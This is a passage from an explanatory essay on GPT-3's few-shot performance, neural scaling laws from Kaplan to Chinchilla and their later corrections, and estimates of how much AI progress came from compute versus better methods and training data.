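Brown and colleagues trained eight models of almost the same design as GPT-2, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest is GPT-3. In the zero-shot tests, the models got only an instruction or a question. In the one-shot tests they also got one solved example, and in the few-shot tests they got as many as would fit in the model's input, typically 10 to 100. The parameters stayed the same during testing, because the examples were part of the text the model had to continue.

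A few-shot arithmetic prompt lists questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" with their answers and ends with an unanswered question. Ordinary documents contain similar sequences, such as glossaries and answer keys, and a model can predict the later items better if it picks up the pattern from the earlier ones. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the options, usually adjusting for length, and counted the most probable option as its answer.

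| Test (% correct) | No examples | One example | Few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| RACE, high school part | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 |

Examples in the prompt helped most when the task was unfamiliar or its format was unclear. They did almost nothing for school science, where a few solved questions don't supply the missing knowledge. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size whether the prompt contained no examples, one example or several, and it rose fastest with several. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces this result and describes the ability to learn from examples in the prompt as mostly absent in GPT-2,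 though Radford and colleagues had already put examples in GPT-2's input for translation and factual questions.

In the SAT analogy questions, the task is to choose a pair of words related in the same way as a given pair. For example, "audacious is to boldness" matches "sanctimonious is to hypocrisy". GPT-3 scored 65.2%, while college applicants averaged 57% and guessing would yield 20%. This was a narrow win on a question type the SAT had dropped in 2005.

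Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. Its accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and about 10% with five. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half the two-digit additions right. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the team searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed some. But GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating the answers rather than recalling them.

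GPT-3 also wrote better prose than earlier models. About 80 people tried to distinguish real news articles from ones GPT-3 had written, each around 200 words long. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Another group was right 86% of the time when the fake articles came from a deliberately bad model.

All this came with very little change in method. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which records a discussion among researchers, says participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. The filtered web pages collected for GPT-3 came to 570 gigabytes, a figure that both this report and the AI Index give for all of its training text. Training used less than half of those pages but went through Wikipedia, which GPT-3's developers considered better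 text, more than three times.

GPT-3's training run covered about 210 billion words, at about 0.7 words per token. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that an American child hears about 6 million words a year. At that rate, hearing as many words as GPT-3 processed in training would take 35,000 years.

### What was still missing for examinations

GPT-3 did poorly on exam questions. On the harder school science questions it scored about 52%, while the best fine-tuned system scored 78.5%. On the high school part of RACE it scored 46.8%, against 90% for the best fine-tuned system. GPT-1 had scored 57.4% on the same part two years earlier, with about 1/1,500 as many parameters, because it had been trained on RACE questions. GPT-3 also answered fewer than half the questions correctly on MMLU, a later collection of exam questions that includes university subjects.

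Brown and colleagues listed many of GPT-3's weaknesses themselves. The model contradicted itself and lost coherence in long passages. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance. They thought this might be because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and so cannot reread the first sentence after seeing the second. They also could not tell how often GPT-3 learned a task from the examples and how often it recognised one from its training. The symbol-removal test suggests some real learning, since the task is artificial and GPT-3 could hardly do it without examples.

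The most basic thing GPT-3 lacked for taking examinations was post-training, so it did not reliably follow instructions. When researchers gave it the opening sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. To get it to write an article, they had to show it three complete articles first. An exam paper normally doesn't include comparable examples, such as model answers to the same kind of question.

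GPT-3 was also limited by going straight to the answer in these tests, with no intermediate steps. Wei shows how hard that is by asking his audience to pretend to be ChatGPT and at once start typing the square of ((8 − 2) × 3 + 4)³ / 8. This is easy to work out on paper. The bracket comes to 22, its cube is 10,648, an eighth of that is 1,331, and the square is 1,771,561. A model that has to answer immediately must do all of this before it produces the first digit. GPT-3 got only 21.3% of much simpler problems right, such as 9 × (7 + 5).

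GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,400 words, which had to include the instructions, any examples, the question and the answer. A long legal scenario and an essay in reply might not fit, and the model could not read diagrams. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually reach its limits. They suggested adding images, learning from human judgements and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. OpenAI later used the last two for ChatGPT.

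## Why does a larger training run predict text better?

Bigger models have room for rarer facts, as Wei suggested, and more training text contains more examples of them. The improvement is so regular that OpenAI could use a short formula, called a scaling law, to estimate GPT-4's final loss from far smaller runs. Researchers found the formula by fitting curves to the results of training runs. They looked for explanations afterwards and still disagree about them.

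### The first power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu provided early evidence in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same data, using about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied the error by the same factor. For translation the exponent was 0.128, so the factor was 2^−0.128, or about 0.92.

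Most theories at the time gave an exponent of 0.5 or 1, which meant that doubling the data would remove 29% or 50% of the error. The measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but left the exponent unchanged. The power law did not hold at either extreme, because a network with very little data did hardly better than guessing, and with enough data the error should level off at a floor no model can get below.

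Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for transformers, covering parameters and training compute as well as data. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion.

| What grows | Exponent | Loss after one doubling | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 95% | About 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 94% | About 1,500-fold |
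| Training compute | 0.050 | 97% | About a millionfold |

Each row assumes that nothing else limits the model. Extra data helps little if the network is tiny, and a huge network soon learns all it can from a small dataset. The last column extends the formulas further than they can hold, since they let the prediction error fall toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the trends must level off eventually, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every next word.

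The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A transformer with six very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a transformer with 48 narrower layers, the shape used in GPT-2.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded from these laws that "big models may be more important than big data." They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

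The equations in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" conflict at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for so little text. The paper suggests that this might be the point at which a transformer has learned everything that text can reliably teach. A simpler explanation is that the paper recommended too little text.

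### Gopher and Chinchilla

Developers mostly followed the advice. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, but was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then tested the advice with more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment, they tried a range of model sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. A model that was too small lacked capacity, while one that was too large used up the budget after too few tokens, so every budget had a best size in between. When the budget rose tenfold, the best size and the best number of tokens each rose about threefold.

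Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The predicted loss is E + A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text.

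For Gopher, 280 billion to the power of 0.34 is about 7,800, and 406.4 divided by 7,800 is 0.052. The other terms work the same way. The table compares Gopher with Chinchilla, which the team trained to test the formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
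| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss from the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. With the same compute, a model 1% smaller could have trained on 1% more tokens. The loss due to model size would have risen by 0.34% of 0.052, while the loss due to limited data would have fallen by 0.28% of 0.251, about four times as much. Chinchilla used slightly more compute than Gopher, but that explains only a little of the gap between the two models' losses. Training Gopher on more tokens with that extra compute would have lowered its loss by about 0.01.

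A gap of 0.06 in loss means that Chinchilla typically gives the true next token about 6% more probability than Gopher does. The models' exam results differed more. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also needed less computation to run, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

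The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla used a better version of the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and a slightly different mix of text. It was also trained on over four times as many tokens, so its training text was more likely to include test material, though Hoffmann and colleagues considered this less of a concern for MMLU than for tests of text prediction. They also had only these two large models to compare.

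Still, "about 20 tokens per parameter" became the standard rule of thumb. With GPT-3's compute, the rule gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Following it improved predictions for the same compute, so estimates of progress count it as an improvement in method.

### Why the two teams disagreed

Both teams expressed their advice as an exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.73, or 0.88 before a correction for how they had trained their models. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.5. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approximately recreated the earlier set-up and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. These are their results on one of two datasets:

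| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Approximately as in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also counting the arithmetic in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, accounts for little of the arithmetic in a large model, but it accounted for about 90% in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained. Leaving it out of the compute count therefore greatly understated how much compute small models used.

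Training begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the parameters, gradually rises from a very small value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which could be longer than a sensible training run for a small model. Small models therefore had to train for too long just to get past the warm-up. This made the best number of tokens look too high at low compute, so it seemed to grow very slowly as compute increased.

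In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed most of the difference between the two results to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its starting list of numbers. With 50,257 tokens and 512 numbers for each, the table has 25.7 million parameters, more than all six layers of a small transformer of that width. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes in the earlier study, left the embeddings out of the count, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

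The two explanations overlap because both involve omissions that matter mainly in small models. Counting probably explains only part of the gap, since it closed less than two fifths of it in the experiments of Porian and colleagues. But both studies support an exponent of about 0.5, and both found that the learning rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested as the explanation, made little difference.

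### An error in Chinchilla's formula

The Chinchilla formula also had a mistake. With its published constants, the best ratio for a model trained with Chinchilla's compute is about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the constants did not fit them well. The stated margin of error was also so narrow that justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

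One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting value was so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit even worse.

Besiroglu and colleagues got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which halves the gap between them. Chinchilla's size and data penalties become 0.081 and 0.075, so shifting compute between model size and data would barely lower the loss. The best ratio returns to about 20 tokens per parameter.

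*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reread the same graph with a more precise method. It confirmed an exponent of about 0.50 but found a margin of error more than forty times wider than the original, so the rule of thumb has held up better than the formula.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

A developer who can afford only one very large run can't tune it by trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used small models to forecast the result instead. It trained them by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

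$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

*C* is the training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the floor. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from it. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

This was a long way to extrapolate. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a ten-thousandfold increase in well-allocated compute shrinks the avoidable part of the loss to about a fifth of its size. OpenAI published neither its constants nor the amount of compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Forecasting an exam score from a loss is a separate problem.

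One success doesn't show that such forecasts are generally reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most and least optimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this difference arose because the standard fitting method often stops short of the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

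The differences are large partly because the curve is so flat. At Chinchilla's scale, lowering the loss by just 1% takes about twice the compute, so a small error in the loss forecast becomes a large error in the compute forecast. OpenAI's task was easier because it was forecasting the loss for a known amount of compute, and its curve had three constants to fit instead of five.

### Explanations that start from the text

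Many theories trace the power law to the fact that some things in language are common and a great many are rare. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or a rule of grammar, and that the network learns the most frequently useful pieces first.

Suppose that the first piece adds 1 unit to the loss until the network learns it, the second adds 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. The unlearned pieces add up to about a tenth of a unit once the network knows the first ten, and about a hundredth once it knows the first hundred. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. If the contributions shrank more slowly, as 1/k^1.35 for the kth piece, then learning ten times as many pieces would reduce the loss from unlearned pieces to about 45% of its previous value. In the corrected Chinchilla formula,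 having ten times as many parameters reduces the size penalty by almost exactly the same proportion.

Under this theory, a model can also learn one skill quite suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies fit the theory. But the theory assumes that these frequencies follow a power law without explaining why. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law from a more basic model of data, in which networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, show that the uneven frequencies of words are enough to produce a scaling law in a toy model that predicts each word from only the previous one.

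None of these theories starts from a real text and calculates its exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the amount of data. They use two measurements:

- **Correlation between words.** Tokens that are close together are strongly related, and the relationship weakens with distance *n* roughly as 1/n^β. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.)
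- **Value of context.** The next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. The remaining avoidable uncertainty shrinks roughly as 1/n^γ.

A small sample of text contains chance patterns that hide weak relationships between tokens. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so more text reveals relationships over longer distances. The relationships weaken with distance n as n^−β, and β was 0.88 in a collection of simple children's stories. Ten times as much text therefore extended the usable context by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or 3.7. The avoidable loss falls with context length n as n^−γ. With γ at 0.34, the longer context cut this loss to 3.7^−0.34, or 64% of its previous value. In general, the avoidable loss falls with the amount of text D as D^(−γ/(2β)). The exponent γ/(2β) is 0.19 for the stories and 0.14 for a set of Wikipedia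 articles, and both values agreed well with the losses of transformers trained on those texts.

This is a stricter test than fitting a curve, because the theory has no constants left to adjust. But counting long contexts directly is impossible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, which means it isn't a measurement of the text alone. Their tests also reached only a few tens of tokens of usable context, and the theory doesn't cover the effect of model size.

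### An explanation that starts from the network

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents have little to do with the text. A softmax can approach a probability of 1 for the right token but never reach it, and the closer it gets, the smaller the adjustments training makes. By their account, this slowdown makes the data penalty inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of tokens, so eight times as much text halves it. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent of one third in toy models, including when the softmax is in a middle layer, as it is in attention.

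For model size, they argue that one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the network's width and another to its depth. Doubling the width and depth together halves the size penalty and multiplies the number of parameters by about eight, so this exponent is also one third. The text affects only the constants that multiply each term.

The Chinchilla results are compatible with this, since the two published fits gave data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of one third. But Liu and Gore acknowledge that curves with freely chosen exponents also fit well, so the agreement is weak evidence.

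The two approaches differ on what happens when the text changes. Cagnetta and colleagues predict that the exponent will change too, and in their experiments it did, even though the network design stayed the same. The range of exponents that Hestness and colleagues found in different fields is consistent with this, though their networks also differed in design and in how error was measured. Liu and Gore can reply that their exponents apply only to large, well-trained models, and that the experiments with stories and Wikipedia articles were small. Training large models on several very different kinds of text would be a better test.

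Even a settled theory of the exponents would not explain the constants A, B and E, which are still fitted to data and largely determine how much compute is needed to reach a given loss. Developers also can't use these theories to predict which facts or skills a model will have at a given loss.

### Why scaling is harder than the formula

Buying more computers isn't enough to get the progress the formula predicts, because the formula describes training runs that went well, and a larger run has more ways to go badly. The numbers passing through a deep network can grow or shrink from layer to layer until training breaks down. Settings that suit a small model may not suit a large one. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss was clearly worse when the learning rate schedule assumed a run more than 25% longer than the real one, so developers have to choose the run's length before they start.

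Some faults hardly show at small scale. If a programming error leaks a trace of the next token into the input, a small model may not be able to use it, while a large one learns to rely on it and then writes nonsense without it. Other failures remain unexplained. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed five Chinchilla runs that used very little text for the size of the model, some with losses up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar compute.

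The formula also applies to one kind of text at a time, so each new mixture needs new constants. Developers spend much of their effort choosing and cleaning text because the skills they care about affect few of the tokens in ordinary web pages. The original runs made less than one pass through their data, so the formula doesn't show how well training on repeated text would work.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter takes the least compute to reach a given loss, but that calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example was trained on about 870 tokens per parameter.

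The Chinchilla formula is least reliable at such extremes. It treats the size and data penalties as independent, but *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that they interact, and that the formula is off by several percent where size and data are most out of balance. The paper corrects this by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power, which adds one constant to fit. In tests on larger models and datasets than those used for fitting, the change cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on the paper's own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another team's.

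## How much of the progress came from compute, and how much from better methods?

A developer can lower a model's loss by using more training compute or by making better use of the same amount. To compare the two, researchers measure a better method by the compute it saves. Suppose an old method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10²⁰ operations and a new one reaches it with 2.5 × 10¹⁹. The new method needs a quarter of the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 4.

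If a new method needs only a quarter of the compute to match the old one, the developer can use less compute for the same result, or use the full budget and get a model as good as the old method would produce with four times as much. At Chinchilla's scale, where doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 1%, the second option lowers it by about 2%. Gains from better methods multiply with growth in compute, so a fourfold gain and a fourfold increase in budget together have the effect of 16 times the compute.

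By this measure, compute contributed more than better methods up to 2023. However, estimates of the methods' share vary widely, and part of that share depended on the extra compute. In 2026, methods seem to have become more important, at least at Anthropic.

### Growth in training compute

Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate by Sevilla and Roldán cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, it would have grown about 50,000-fold between Karpathy's post and ChatGPT's law exams. Individual developers sometimes increased their compute much faster. OpenAI's training compute rose about 3,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3, compared with 15-fold at the average rate.

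The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds, so its growth can be roughly split among these three factors. Moore's law, the old rule that hardware doubles in power every two years, implies that chips get 1.4 times faster each year. The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days in 2017. Outside estimates usually put today's largest runs at three to four months, according to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. Runs have therefore become about 30 times longer in just under nine and a half years, or 1.4 times longer each year. The rest of the growth must come from using more chips.

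| Source of growth | Approximate factor per year |
|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.4 |
| Longer runs | 1.4 |
| More chips | 2.0 |
| All three together (before rounding) | 4.1 |

The figure for longer runs is based on only two data points. Chips designed for neural networks have also probably improved faster than Moore's law, so the increase in the number of chips would explain less of the growth.

In this split, chip time per training run (the number of chips multiplied by how long they run) grew nearly threefold a year, so spending on it would have grown just as fast if the hourly price of a chip had stayed the same. Longer runs can't add to the growth in compute for many more years. If runs keep lengthening at the same rate, the largest would last more than a year by the end of 2030, and the models might be out of date before they were finished.

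GPT-4 was still close to the trend in training compute. It probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and growth of 4.1-fold a year from GPT-3 gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ for its release date. By mid-2026 the same trend reaches about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Yet according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, including some that were the most capable available. That is less than a fifteenth of what the trend predicts. Other developers may have used more. The figure also covers only single training runs, and Anthropic uses a lot of additional compute for experiments and for generating training text.

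### An estimate from published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast methods improved between 2012 and 2023. They collected perplexities from about 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves. For about 231 models, they also had the publication date, parameter count and amount of training data. The test texts were Wikipedia articles and the Penn Tree Bank, which researchers had used long enough that old models could be compared with new ones.

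The team started from the Chinchilla formula and let both penalties shrink over time:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

*Y* is the year of publication, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which better methods reduce the size and data penalties. The formula treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really has. Suppose better methods double this effective size every 21 months and the effective amount of text every 14 months. In 42 months, effective size doubles twice and effective text doubles three times. Because compute is proportional to size times text, effective compute doubles five times in that period, or once every 8.4 months.

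The periods of 21 and 14 months are invented, but 8.4 months is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, while the compute developers used grew 4.1-fold a year. Because such factors multiply, researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where two doublings count for twice as much as one. On that scale, compute accounts for about three fifths of the combined growth. From May 2015 to January 2023, these rates compound to factors of about 2,000 for better methods and 50,000 for compute.

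The 95% interval for the halving time is wide, running from about 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, a halving every 14 months compounds to a gain of about 400-fold, and a halving every 5 months to about 17-million-fold. Later work usually quotes only a single figure, 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

The data also make the two contributions hard to separate. Newer models tended to be larger as well as better designed, so a fitted formula can easily attribute gains from compute to better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this could reduce the estimated gain from methods about tenfold. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of their formula. Their preferred version assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but versions that let this proportion vary with the size of the run fitted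 the data nearly as well.

### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training models. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the encoding of word positions, the steps that keep the network's numbers in a stable range, and the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. For most of them, the older version needed less than twice as much compute.

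The changes also had a smaller combined effect than their separate results suggested. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9-fold. Some of the changes presumably fix the same problem, so their gains overlap.

Other improvements were hard to test in this way, so the team took estimates from earlier studies. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a network's parameters for each token, gave a gain of about 2x. Better ways of splitting text into tokens gave 1.68x, and better choice of training text gave at most 3x. Multiplied together, these come to about 10x. At small scale, the known improvements explain a gain of less than 100x, far below 22,000x.

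The team found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and comparing how quickly the loss fell as compute grew. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A transformer with older components improved at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so the gain from the newer components stayed about the same as compute grew.

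The widening gap follows from a difference in exponents. Suppose that an LSTM and a transformer are equally good at some small amount of compute *C*₀. As compute grows, the LSTM's avoidable loss falls as *C*^−0.05 and the transformer's as *C*^−0.06. These exponents are invented for the example:

| Compute | LSTM's avoidable loss | Transformer's avoidable loss | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
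| *C*₀ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A million times *C*₀ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 10 |
| A trillion times *C*₀ | 0.25 | 0.19 | 100 |

The losses of LSTMs and transformers never look very different, but loss falls so slowly as compute increases that an LSTM would need a great deal more compute to match a transformer.

Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text also helps more at larger scale. The older rule from Kaplan and colleagues gives similar results for small amounts of compute, but it gets further from the best division as compute grows.

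Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute levels of 2023 and got this reconstruction of the total gain over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the advice of Kaplan and colleagues | 352 | 72% |
| Switching to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The transformer and Chinchilla's rule together make up 88% of the total. On a logarithmic scale, the reconstruction covers about four fifths of the estimated 22,000-fold gain, though it falls short by a factor of more than six.

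These results make it harder to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. If they are right, much of the transformer's advantage existed only for developers who had the compute to use it. A researcher who kept to a 2015 compute budget would have gained little from the next eight years of better methods. The estimated pace of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Measured against an LSTM, methods seem to improve every year even if nobody invents anything, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute and compute grows every year. Measured against an early transformer, later changes to the network gave a small, roughly constant gain.

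The weak point is the extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ operations, and training GPT-3 took about three million times as many. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that curves that fit the data equally well can disagree widely when extended by a factor of only 300. In the invented example above, changing the transformer's exponent from 0.060 to 0.058 would reduce the gain in the last row from 100 to 45.

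The evidence on exponents is mixed too. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the error without changing the exponent, but Gundlach and colleagues point to a study of speech by Droppo and Elibol in which transformers improved faster than LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues' own curves put the transformer's gain at 2017 compute levels at about 77, close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues estimated by a very different method. This agreement is reassuring for 2017, but the figure of 352 lies further along the curve. The share for Chinchilla's rule assumes that developers followed the older advice until 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

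### Better text, and how much of it is left

Gundlach and colleagues left the choice of training text out of their total because they considered the estimates too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured its effect directly. They took published recipes for building models and public collections of text from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Comparing losses would have been unfair because a model does better on text that resembles its training data.

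With 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements gave a 12.0-fold gain from better text and a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold, or one doubling every 13 months. That is slower than Ho and colleagues' central estimate but within their interval.

The gain from text is four times the highest figure that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies. It may not hold for large models. Patel and Han point out that junk in the training text does more harm to a small network, which has little capacity, while a large one can absorb some of it. They also warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. Much of that work made very large runs possible by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that a test with small models can't measure.

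Training data improved mostly because developers collected more text and filtered it better. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019 modelled on GPT-2's training data, has about 9 billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion in 2022. Patel and Han write of hundreds of trillions of tokens for the largest models of 2026. Newer collections draw on scrapes of the whole web, and their developers sometimes train a separate model to predict which pages will improve results.

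Training text should grow with the square root of compute under Chinchilla's rule, so compute growth of 4.1-fold a year means roughly doubling the text every year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 18 trillion tokens. According to Patel and Han, developers who train smaller models for longer use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule suggests. At that upper limit, a run with the same compute would need ten times as many tokens, or about 180 trillion.

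A shortage of text does not seem to have stopped progress so far. One estimate from around the end of 2024 was that natural text would not seriously limit training below about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, and that developers might stretch the supply to 5 × 10²⁸. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a sixtieth of the lower figure. But under Chinchilla's rule, a run of 6 × 10²⁷ operations needs only about 140 trillion tokens, so developers who train small models on far more text than the rule suggests could run out much sooner.

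Good text is scarcer than text in general, so a developer who filters very strictly has to train on the same pages dozens of times. This gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Developers also train on synthetic text written by other models, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can replace new human writing. If it can't, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall, though they see no particular sign of that.

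### The loss curves of 2026

Ho and colleagues studied models only up to 2023, after which leading developers published little about their training. OpenAI broke with this practice in November 2026, when Pachocki released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. He acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

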